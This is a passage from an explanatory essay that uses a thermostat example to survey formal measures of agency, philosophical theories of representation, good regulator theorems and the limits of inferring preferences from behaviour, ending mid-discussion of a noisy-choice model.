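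### An agent or a device

Several researchers, including some at DeepMind, have turned ideas like Dennett's into mathematical definitions. Anyone who uses one of these definitions has to make some choices and then accept the result.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which pursues a goal, rather than a device, which only reacts. They tried this on a triangle moving around a small maze that contained four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses were rules that linked the triangle's next move to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. The agent hypotheses were that it was heading for one of the balloons, usually by the best route. They gave the two kinds equal probability at the start. If the moves have probability A on the agent hypotheses and D on the device hypotheses, then

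probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

When the triangle went round in circles, D was more than 200 million times as large as A. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, A was more than 900 times as large as D. The researchers couldn't choose these results once they had chosen the hypotheses.

But the choice of hypotheses could reverse a result. On one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent explained these moves better than a device if agents could change their goals, but a device explained them better if they couldn't. On another run the triangle followed the walls, and a device explained its path better. The four possible goals were all balloons, so avoiding walls was not among them, though Orseau and colleagues noted that one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to do that.

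They describe the thermostat as being on a "knife edge", because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". In one version of their method, each extra bit in a description halves its initial probability. If the two descriptions are equally long and predict equally well, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half. If the goal description is three bits shorter and still predicts equally well, the probability is 8/9. The lengths depend on the language used for the descriptions, so someone has to choose that language too.

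Our proportional thermostat is easier to classify, at least if the only goal we consider is keeping the room at 20. When it is 0 outside, holding the room at 20 takes 2,000 watts, but the heater supplies 1,800. The device rule predicts this output exactly and the goal doesn't, so each reading adds to the evidence that the thermostat is a device. We could keep the agent hypothesis by supposing that the thermostat also has the goal of limiting heating bills.

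### A heater that cools

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently.

They illustrate this with a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips the opposite way. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse will start going left. A second test separates what the mouse wants from its means of getting it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop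 adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

Suppose someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools. The thermostat will still follow its old rule. If the room is at 19 and it is 10 outside, the machine takes 900 watts out of the room while another 900 escape through the walls. The thermostat makes the machine work harder as the room gets colder, but it never changes its rule, so Kenton and colleagues say that it isn't an agent.

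The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They think simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But this larger system includes people, who already had goals. The second test may give it a different goal, too. If everyone wore heated clothes and no longer cared how warm their rooms were, the designers would stop adapting their thermostats to different heaters. So the goal would be people's comfort, and 20 degrees would only be a means to it.

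On this definition, someone has to choose where the system ends, which variables to include and which changes to try. Experiments then show whether the system's rule changes. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise one of these choices, because the method distinguishes ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanisms", such as the rule it follows, without defining the difference. They show that we can describe the same mouse with or without mechanisms, and that the method finds an agent only if we include them.

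### Scoring a thermostat

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They don't assume that it pursues the goal perfectly, and use whichever level of competence predicts best. For a single choice between n options,

score = average of ln p(choice) − ln(1/n)

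where p is the probability that the assumption gave to the option the system took. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives 80 per cent to that direction, so

score = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the most that anything can score on a choice between two options.

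Nora and Piet's thermostat can only turn its heater on or off. Suppose the goal is to move the room back towards 20, and we check the thermostat whenever the room has drifted out of its range. It always makes the right choice and scores 0.69 each time. If a dirty contact made it choose wrongly one time in five, it would score 0.19. But a thermostat wired backwards, which always makes the wrong choice, also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score, though for simplicity they don't.

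The score depends heavily on what we measure and how finely we measure it. Any system that follows a fixed rule gets a perfect score for pursuing its own actions, so scoring a thermostat on whether it flips its own switch would be uninformative. If we record our proportional heater only as on or off, it appears to have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. But if we record its output in steps of 100 watts, assuming that goal would lead us to wrongly predict 2,000 watts on a freezing day.

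The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested simulated agents that took the best possible route across a grid beside a cliff. The score was 37.8 when the agent had to reach one particular square and 16.8 when any of three squares would do, because more ways of behaving achieve an easier goal. For the same reason, keeping a room between 0 and 40 degrees is weaker evidence of a goal than keeping it within half a degree of 20.

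In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a way to separate how far a system pursues a goal from how able it is to achieve it. As Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the method first measures what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best those abilities allow. Someone chooses the task and the tests of ability, and the result measures how fully the system uses its abilities. A thermostat with a weak heater would not score lower for a cold room in a blizzard. Ours would score lower for a cold room on a freezing day, because its heater can produce 2,700 watts and holding the room at 20 degrees would take only 2,000.

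### Whether these measurements are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these methods measures something objective. They imagine a mouse next to a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. Wandering at random is then as good a way of reaching the black hole as any, and whether the mouse counts as seeking it depends on how we set up the model. They also ask whether an ordinary mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. They conclude that the scores measure only how well a way of modelling fits a system.

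Examining a system's internals may not reveal whether it has a goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly. But it might only show that their program used the wrong method, and sorting points into two groups isn't much of a goal.

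They are right that every score depends on a model, but so does a temperature in degrees, and whether a model fits is still a fact about the system. Orseau and colleagues were free to choose the four balloons, but after that they couldn't make the circling triangle score as an agent.

Unlike Kelvin's two temperature scales, which always agreed about which of two things was hotter, these definitions disagree even about whether an ordinary thermostat is an agent. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, Kenton and colleagues say it isn't an agent unless we include its makers, and it can get the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

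According to the online essay *We are confused about agency*, this may be as much agreement as we should expect. The essay compares agency with life, which has many forms and mechanisms but some common principles. One reader replied that the flaws in present theories are clues to a much better one, as the flaws in physics before Einstein were. If so, the better theory should tell us whether a thermostat's designers are part of the agent, which for now is up to whoever applies the definition.

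## What a thermostat represents

McCarthy wondered whether his upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold. A thermostat can be mistaken only if it has what philosophers call a representation, an inner state that stands for something else and can do so incorrectly. The most likely candidate in a thermostat is the curve of the metal strip, which could stand for the temperature of the room, the temperature of the strip itself, or nothing.

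### A candle by the sensor

Suppose someone puts a candle beside our proportional thermostat, so that the strip is always 5 degrees warmer than the room. (We can ignore the little heat that the candle adds to the room.) The heater still gives 900 watts for every degree by which the strip is below 20, but the strip is now at T + 5:

100 × (T − O) = 900 × (20 − (T + 5))

T = 13.5 + O/10

When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 13.5 instead of 18. The strip is at 18.5, so the heater gives only 1,350 watts.

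Nora says the thermostat is wrong about the room, because it responds to a room at 13.5 as if it were at 18.5. Piet says it is right about its strip, which is at 18.5, and that it never represented the room. They could still disagree after measuring every temperature in the house.

Psychologists similarly dispute whether infants represent what other people believe or only track how they behave (Shea, 2018, *Representation in Cognitive Science*). Researchers may agree about what a creature responds to and what it does, and still disagree about what it represents. The same problem affects claims about what people care about. If a father cares about his daughter's safety, some state of his must be about her, not just about his own feeling of reassurance.

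### Dretske and the function of indicating

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this theory cannot account for error, because anything that might have been an error becomes part of what the state means. Suppose you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The paper caused the state that usually means "cat", so on this theory the state means "cat or crumpled paper", and you made no mistake.

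The strip could be at 18.5 degrees because the room is at 18.5, or because the room is at 13.5 and a candle is warming the strip. If the strip's curve represents that one or the other of these is true, the thermostat is right in both cases, and a candle could never make it wrong.

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from a strict kind of correlation, which he called indication. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if, in that neighbourhood, it rings only when someone is there. If people began to make doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels rang them, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. Indication alone can't explain error, so in 1986 Dretske added the idea of function. On his account, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can be wrong because things can fail to perform their functions.

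Engineers put the strip in a thermostat to indicate the temperature of the room. The strip doesn't indicate that temperature when a candle is beside it, so Dretske's theory seems to support Nora.

But Dretske illustrated a difficulty with bacteria that live in the sea and cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and lead them down to sediment with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths instead. The magnets have then misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured both functions, because the magnets indicated the sediment by indicating the field.

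The strip has the same two functions. The engineers could make it indicate the room's temperature only by making it indicate its own. If indicating its own temperature is its function, Piet is right. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, the problem of how a state can be about a distant cause rather than the nearer causes between them.

Dretske first answered that a creature represents the distant cause only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. A woman can tell that a room is cold from her hands, from frost on the window or from what her children say, and she can learn further signs, so no fixed list of nearer causes covers everything that could make her think so. Our thermostat has one strip and can't learn, so on this version its strip doesn't definitely represent the room. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of nearer causes is eventually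 complete. The requirement also seems to imply that senses we are born with can't misrepresent anything until we learn. Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers still disagree about whether it would have solved the problem.

Karen Neander proposed a simpler rule. If selection favoured a system for responding to a distant cause by responding to a near one, the system represents the distant cause. The engineers made the strip respond to its own temperature so that it would respond to the room's. It therefore represents the room's temperature, and the candle causes an error.

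But the rule may imply that the strip represents something further away than we expected. Suppose a gardener puts the thermostat in a greenhouse so that the heater will respond to frost outside. The strip responds to the greenhouse air as a means of responding to the frost, so it seems to represent the frost.

### What the signal is used for

Another approach looks at what a state makes a system do, rather than at what causes the state. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates it with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. On hearing the eagle call, a monkey looks up. Papineau thinks the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls, because looking up is useful when there is an eagle. More generally, if a state R leads to behaviour B, whose biological purpose is E, then R represents whatever condition ensures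 that B brings about E.

Papineau's theory belongs to a family called teleosemantics, from the Greek word for purpose. In living things, purposes come ultimately from natural selection. A thermostat can get its purpose from its designers, just as a watch can get one from a watchmaker.

Nora and Piet's original thermostat, which is either on or off, is easy to interpret in this way. The strip keeps the heater off so that the room won't get too hot, which is right only if the room is already warm enough. If a candle heats the strip and keeps the heater off in a room at 16 degrees, the thermostat misrepresents the room as warm enough.

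It is harder to say what the strip in the proportional thermostat represents. When the strip is at 18.5, the heater gives 1,350 watts, which would hold the room at exactly 20 if it were 6.5 degrees outside. If the thermostat's purpose is to keep the room at 20, Papineau's formula implies that the strip represents the outside temperature. That representation would nearly always be wrong, even without a candle, since this thermostat hardly ever brings a room to 20. We can avoid this result if we say the thermostat's purpose is only to give colder rooms more heat. But its behaviour doesn't make clear which purpose it has, so what the strip represents depends on the purpose we ascribe to the thermostat.

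One purpose can also serve another. A frog catches an insect in order to swallow it, digest it and eventually reproduce, so its visual signal might mean "insect", "food" or "chance of offspring". Papineau answers that each part of an animal has a specific function, the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. The heart's function is to pump blood, and if that blood carries no oxygen, the lungs may be at fault. Similarly, a thermostat hasn't failed if someone with a fever shivers in a warm room, so its strip represents temperature, not comfort.

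A signal can also have several uses. Suppose the manufacturer connects the strip to a second switch, which cuts the power before the plastic casing melts. This switch has to respond to the temperature at the casing, so the candle causes no error. The same curve would then be wrong for the heater and right for the switch. On Papineau's theory, the number of uses a signal has can affect what it represents, and we can count the uses by opening the casing.

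Abram Demski gives biology a smaller role in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, where he holds that something means what it has been optimized to reflect. On this view, the strip is about the room because people adjusted it to fit the room. The room isn't about the strip, even though each is equally good evidence of the other. The heater, by contrast, changes the room to fit the dial. If anything in a thermostat resembles a value, it is the dial setting, while the curve of the strip is more like a belief.

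Demski allows more than one optimization process to act on the same symbol. If a man says "wire" when he means a hose, he is trying to make the word correspond to hoses, while everyone who corrects him is trying to keep it for wires. Demski thinks that the man does mean a hose and also that "wire" doesn't mean that. Two processes could act on a thermostat in the same way. A factory that tests strips in water baths is optimizing them to reflect their own temperature, while an electrician who mounts the thermostat well away from the radiator is optimizing it to reflect the room's. The candle then causes an error by the electrician's standard but not by the factory's.

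### Shea's account

Shea explains representation by both correlation and success at a task. A system's task is an outcome that it reliably produces in varied circumstances and that natural selection, learning or something similar has helped to establish. A state represents the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system achieves that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* point out that Shea defines correlation by conditional probabilities. The state only has to make the condition more or less likely, whereas Dretske's indication required certainty.

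Suppose the thermostat's task is to keep the room warm in changing weather. The strip's curve is correlated with the temperature of the strip, the room and the air outside. If we hung the thermostat in the cellar, the curve would match the strip's own temperature as closely as before, but the living room would get cold. So the correlation with the room's temperature explains the thermostat's success. Shea's account therefore seems to support Nora too, without a separate rule about means and ends. But this result depends on what we take the task to be. If the task were to protect the casing from heat, the relevant correlation would be with the temperature near the strip.

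### Swampman

For Dretske and Papineau, what a state represents depends on its history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a case in which this seems odd. Lightning in a swamp produces, by coincidence, a perfect replica of him. Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But evolution never selected any part of him and he has never learned anything, so on their view his states have no functions and he has no beliefs or desires.

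The same could happen to a thermostat. If lightning in a scrapyard produced an exact copy of ours and we hung it by the candle, the room would still settle at 13.5. But nobody made the copy to track anything, so it couldn't misrepresent the room's temperature. Dretske defended a similar conclusion by imagining that a storm produced a replica of his old Tercel, except that the needle on its fuel gauge never moves. He said the gauge isn't broken, even though we would want to call it that, because nobody designed it to do anything.

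Papineau compares his theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. He thinks an imaginary Swampman is no more an objection to teleosemantics than an imaginary liquid in the lakes is to chemistry, though he concedes that a real Swampman would make the theory false. He also doubts that we would gain anything by leaving history out. Someone could define watches without mentioning watchmakers, but every real watch has a maker, and to understand its mechanism we have to work out what the maker meant the parts to do.

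Demski treats this as a choice between two senses of "optimized". The historical sense requires that some process actually did the optimizing, so Swampman's first thoughts are about nothing. The structural sense requires only that we can predict many of his features by assuming that they serve a purpose, so his thoughts have meaning from the start. But the structural sense has a drawback too, because if atoms of gas somewhere in the universe drifted for a moment into the shape of "1+1=2", that shape would mean something.

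Demski suggests that Swampman would soon qualify even in the historical sense, because his brain begins to optimize his thoughts to fit the world as he looks around and corrects his first impressions. Shea also counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, which could give functions to Swampman but not to the thermostat from the scrapyard.

Demski is probably right that this is a choice, since everyone in the debate agrees about what is in Swampman's brain and how it got there. But Papineau's theory also claims that everything that represents has a history of selection or design, and that could be false.

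### The steam engine without representations

All these theories assume that the strip represents something. Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that a device can control a quantity without representing anything. His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s to keep their speed steady. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve.

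If the engine runs steadily, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle depends on how fast the spindle turns. For light arms of length l,

cos θ = g / (lΩ²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and Ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. Arms half a metre long hang at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times. It is tempting to say that the angle represents the speed.

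Van Gelder resisted the idea that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The formula holds only when the engine is running steadily. If the load suddenly comes off, the engine speeds up before the arms can swing out. The angle and the speed also continuously affect each other, and he thought this relationship too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. The equations for the two together explain what the governor does without using the concept of representation.

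William Bechtel replied in 1998 that we should ask why Watt put the arms there. The valve can't respond to the engine's speed directly, so Watt added arms whose position varies with the speed and which can also move the valve. The arms stand in for the speed, and the valve uses them to respond to it.

Bechtel's reply also deals with the time lag, since a stand-in can be out of date. Van Gelder is right that we can predict the governor's behavior from equations alone, just as we worked out 13.5 degrees without deciding what the strip stood for. He and Bechtel largely agree about how the engine works, but they disagree about how much a state must do to count as a representation. Bechtel requires only that something use the state as a stand-in. Someone might also require that the state be able to stand for something absent, as a woman's thoughts can be about a house she sold years ago. Neither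 the governor's arms nor the thermostat's strip meets that requirement.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to show van Gelder was wrong. According to their paper's title, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

They imagined a regulator that observes the state of a system and chooses an action, with the state and action together producing an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measured by its entropy:

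H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Suppose that it is 10, 0 or −10 degrees outside, with equal chances, and that the regulator can see which. It can keep our room at 20 by supplying 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 watts. The outcome is then certain, and its entropy is 0. With the heater stuck at 2,000 watts, the room would be at 30, 20 or 10, and the entropy would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

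Some optimal regulators are more complex than they need to be. If the house has a gas heater and an electric one, a regulator could toss a coin each day to choose between them without affecting the temperature. Conant and Ashby's theorem excludes such regulators. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it, an optimal regulator that is as simple as possible must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. In our example, this means that the regulator has one response to each kind of weather, although it may respond to different kinds in the same way.

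The theorem is much weaker than the title suggests. It covers only the simplest optimal regulators, not every good one. It assumes that the regulator has access to the whole state of the system, so it never has to infer or remember anything. A card that lists three outdoor temperatures and three heater settings would be enough of a model. Holding the room at 35 degrees in all weather would also count as optimal, since the outcome would be just as certain. The theorem doesn't apply to our thermostat, which can't sense conditions outside and lets the room temperature vary with the weather.

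### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that does apply to thermostats. The result covers regulators that sense only part of their surroundings, but it assumes that time passes in steps and that nothing happens by chance.

We can illustrate their result with a simplified on-off thermostat. The room warms by one degree in each step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when it senses 21 and on when it senses 19. An observer decides that temperatures from 19 to 21 are acceptable. Once it is running, the thermostat and the room go through four combinations:

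(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19)

They never leave this set, and every temperature in it is acceptable, so the thermostat is a good regulator. The observer can ascribe beliefs to it by listing the temperatures that go with each of its states. When it is on, it "believes" the room is at 19 or 20, and when it is off, it "believes" the room is at 20 or 21.

These beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 and heated it for a step would expect 20 or 21. If she then sensed 21, she would conclude that the room was at 21, one of the temperatures that go with "off". If she sensed 20, she would know the temperature exactly, while the thermostat keeps only "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget information in this way. They prove that an observer can always ascribe such beliefs to a good regulator, and that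 on this interpretation the regulator always believes its goal is satisfied.

With the candle beside it, this thermostat senses the same temperatures as before and switches at the same points, but the room's temperature varies between 14 and 16 degrees. An observer can still interpret the thermostat as having beliefs about a room without a candle, in which case it believes the room is at 19 or 20 when it is really at 14 or 15. But another observer could count 14 to 16 degrees as acceptable and include the candle in the thermostat's model of its surroundings, which would make its beliefs true. Both interpretations are consistent with the theorem, so it doesn't show whether Nora or Piet is right.

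Virgo and colleagues accept this. On their view, an observer chooses where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it, although the patterns that make an interpretation possible really are in the system. They also accept that some models are trivial. A doorstop regulates a door, but it has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Our thermostat has two states, so its model is only slightly less trivial than the doorstop's.

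### Agents with many goals

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result in 2025, but about more capable agents. They assumed that the agent can see the full state of its surroundings, and that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on that state and the agent's action and don't change over time. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, and to pursue a wide range of goals that take many steps, succeeding almost as often as any agent could. They showed that anyone who can see how such an agent chooses can work out the probabilities that govern its surroundings.

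The method resembles asking the agent to bet. Suppose an action succeeds three times out of four. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve either by succeeding at most 60 times in 100 attempts or by succeeding more than 60 times, and it must show at the start which it has chosen. A competent agent will choose more than 60. If we keep raising the number, the agent will change its choice at about 75, from which we can infer the action's probability of success. The estimates improve with more competent agents and longer goals.

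So such an agent's behavior contains information about the world, whatever an observer calls it. The theorem doesn't show that the agent stores this information in one place or consults it when acting. It also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. A thermostat's dial has many settings, but at each one the thermostat only compares two temperatures, and we can't learn from its choices how quickly the room loses heat.

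### What Nora and Piet could still find out

Nora and Piet can check whether the electrician chose a spot where the strip would follow the room's temperature, and whether anything besides the heater uses the strip. They could also measure how well the strip's curve matches the room's temperature when there is no candle. Dretske, Papineau and Shea would all accept the results. But Nora and Piet might agree on all this and still disagree about whether a copy from a scrapyard can be wrong, or whether a state counts as a representation only if it can stand for absent things. Those are disagreements about how to define "representation", and the good regulator theorems don't settle them.

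There is more to discover about what a person cares about. Suppose the father's daughter is travelling abroad, and someone forges cheerful letters from her to reassure him. If he cared only about feeling reassured, the letters would be enough. But he may notice that the handwriting is wrong, telephone her hotel, ask her friends, and be alarmed to learn that the letters were forged. That would be good evidence that his concern was about his daughter. Our thermostat has only one strip and no way to check for a candle.

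## Whether behaviour settles what a system values

The father who checks the letters shows what he cares about through his actions. Economists have worked out how much we can learn about a person's preferences from her choices, but they disagree about whether a complete record of those choices would leave anything more to learn.

### What consistent choices reveal

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers without assuming anything about their feelings. On his approach, a woman who buys one thing when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers what she bought. According to *How can neuroscience inform economics* (2004), this simply equates preferences, which we can't observe, with choices, which we can. Whatever she buys therefore counts as what she prefers, but the theory can still be wrong about her, because it also assumes that her choices are consistent.

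Suppose coffee costs £2 and tea costs £1. A woman buys four coffees and one tea for £9, although one coffee and four teas would have cost £6. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys one coffee and four teas for £9, although her previous order would have cost £6. If she always prefers more to drink and her tastes haven't changed, no utility function fits both purchases. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) traces the study of such cases from Samuelson to Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, which identifies exactly which records of purchases a utility function can explain.

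Purchases like these only rank the options, so any numbers in the right order will do. In the 1940s von Neumann and Morgenstern got more out of choices between gambles. Modern versions of their theorem usually list four conditions:

- given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent
- if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C
- if she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B
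- if we mix two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportions, she still prefers the one she preferred before

If she meets all four, we can find utilities whose expected values match her choices. Suppose she prefers a concert to a film, and a film to staying at home. She is indifferent between the film and a gamble that gives her a 60 per cent chance of the concert and otherwise leaves her at home. If we give staying at home a utility of 0 and the concert 1, the film must have 0.6. If we give staying at home 10 and the concert 30, the film must have

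0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22

Utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 therefore describe the same agent as utilities of 10, 22 and 30. Multiplying the first set by 20 and adding 10 gives the second, and both predict the same choices. For example, if the chance of the concert falls to 50 per cent, the gamble is worth 0.5 on the first scale and 20 on the second. Both are less than the utility of the film, so she will see the film. The concert has three times the utility of staying at home on the second scale, but this ratio is not a fact about her, because staying at home has a utility of zero on the first.

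The film's position between the other two outcomes is informative. Utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 would describe a woman with different preferences, who would give up the film for a 55 per cent chance of the concert.

### A summary or a cause

Economists agree about the theorem, but not about what the utility function is. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) defended a strict version of Samuelson's approach. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) summarises Gul and Pesendorfer's position as the view that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

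On this behaviourist view, a utility function summarises someone's choices. Whether any function fits her choices is a fact about her, but once we find one that fits, it is true by construction that she maximises it. We can't explain why she went to the film by saying that it had the highest utility, because that choice is part of what the function summarises.

Mentalists think that a preference is a state of mind that causes choices. On this view, an economist could be wrong about someone's preferences even if he predicted every choice she made. Dietrich and List defend mentalism by comparing economics with other sciences. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories refer to them, and Dietrich and List think we should believe in preferences for the same reason.

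This argument isn't conclusive, because a good theory can refer to an average household with 2.4 members even though no such household exists. The point about evidence is stronger. Physicists have often found ways to detect things that earlier physicists could only postulate. If economists are likewise allowed to use what people say, or measurements of their brains, as evidence, they may be able to decide between two theories that agree about every choice.

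The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that economists can't define preferences by choices, because choices also depend on beliefs. A man who hates fish may order a soup without knowing it contains fish, and his order wouldn't show that he likes fish. A behaviourist could say that he chose "soup that he thinks has no fish in it", but this description includes one of his beliefs.

### Sen's dinner guest

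A record of choices may not even show whether someone is consistent. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and takes the medium one. If the large apple has already gone, he takes the small one, though the medium one is still there. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices, but he follows one principle both times, which is to be polite by never taking the largest apple on offer.

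Sen concluded in 1993 that choices can't be inconsistent by themselves. The statements "it is raining" and "it isn't raining" contradict each other regardless of anyone's aims, but two choices conflict only relative to some aim or principle.

An economist can make the guest's choices consistent by describing his options more fully, so that taking the medium apple when it is the largest counts as a different option from taking it when it isn't. But no two occasions are exactly alike, so we could make any choices consistent by redescribing the options this way. For example, the woman who bought coffee one week and tea the next might have preferred tea in wet weather. Someone has to decide which differences between options matter, and they can't do so from the record of choices alone.

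Dietrich and List point out that several explanations fit the guest's decision to leave the largest apple, including a norm of politeness and a wish for approval. They think one of these can still be correct. For example, if he takes the largest apple as soon as his host leaves the room, he probably wanted approval.

### Three thermostats

Even if we know how to describe the options, we can't infer someone's goals from her behaviour without knowing how good she is at pursuing them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a strong version of this. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. If B is the agent's behaviour, then

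p(R) = B

Behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal. A system's behaviour depends on both its reward function and its planner, which maps reward functions to behaviour, and someone who observes only the behaviour knows neither. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner may ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless.

Nora and Piet's thermostat turns its heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. We can describe it in three ways:

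- A competent seeker of 20 degrees. It gives a score of 1 to any action that moves the room towards 20 and 0 to any other, and picks the action with the highest score.
- A perfectly incompetent avoider of 20 degrees. It gives a score of −1 to any action that moves the room towards 20 and 0 to any other. It would do best by picking the highest score, but always picks the lowest.
- A rule-follower that wants nothing. It gives every action a score of 0 and simply follows the rule "on when cold, off when warm".

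All three switch the heater at the same moments and would do so in any other weather, so watching for longer wouldn't help.

Preferring simple explanations gives us little reason to reject the avoider, even though that hypothesis seems silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Reversing the scores and replacing "highest" with "lowest" turns the seeker into the avoider, so their programs are about equally long. The rule-follower's program contains little besides the rule.

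The same is true of any agent. If a planner and reward function fit its behaviour, a short program can apply the planner to the reward function to produce that behaviour. Another short program can use the behaviour to construct an agent that wants to do exactly what it does, one that wants the opposite and always fails, or one that wants nothing. None of these explanations can be much more complex than the simplest one that fits the behaviour.

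A realistic account of a person is probably much longer than "she wants to do exactly what she does", because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If we always preferred the simplest explanation, we would conclude that she never makes mistakes, or that she wants nothing.

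Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to expect the realistic account to be longer, but they don't prove that it is. Their other results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language that gives whichever explanation they prefer a one-letter name.

These mistakes could matter if a machine were trying to help. If it concluded that our thermostat was trying to avoid 20 degrees and failing, it would try to keep the room away from that temperature. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever such a machine does, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour it has seen and by which its actions are at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

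### What would tell them apart

We could distinguish the three thermostats by how they came about. If an engineer was designing a device to keep a storeroom away from 20 degrees and crossed two wires by mistake, we have some reason to call the result a failed avoider. Perfect incompetence seems less likely in animals. An animal that always chose the worst action would have to be as good at telling actions apart as one that always chose the best, and natural selection would be unlikely to preserve such a waste of ability.

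We could also look inside the thermostat. If it works by a metal strip, it has no separate part that scores actions, which suggests it is a rule-follower. A digital thermostat might store scores in its memory and use a separate routine to pick an action. But even then, minus signs wouldn't prove that it was an avoider. Engineers often write programs that minimise a "cost", and nobody thinks these programs value costs and act against their own values. It would be better evidence if something else used the scores too, such as a warning light that came on whenever the score was low. In an avoider, the light would come on whenever the thermostat was doing what its owner wanted.

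If the scores and the routine are separate, we can experiment by replacing the routine with one that always picks the highest score, while leaving the scores unchanged.

| Thermostat | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker | heats a cold room, not a warm one | heats a cold room, not a warm one |
| Avoider | heats a cold room, not a warm one | heats a warm room, not a cold one |
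| Rule-follower | heats a cold room, not a warm one | has no reason to prefer on or off |

People who have only behaviour to go on have to assume something about the agent's rationality. Many methods of inferring goals assume that an agent makes random mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. A common version makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If turning on the heater in a cold room has a value of 2 and leaving it off has 0, the probability of turning it on is

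e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

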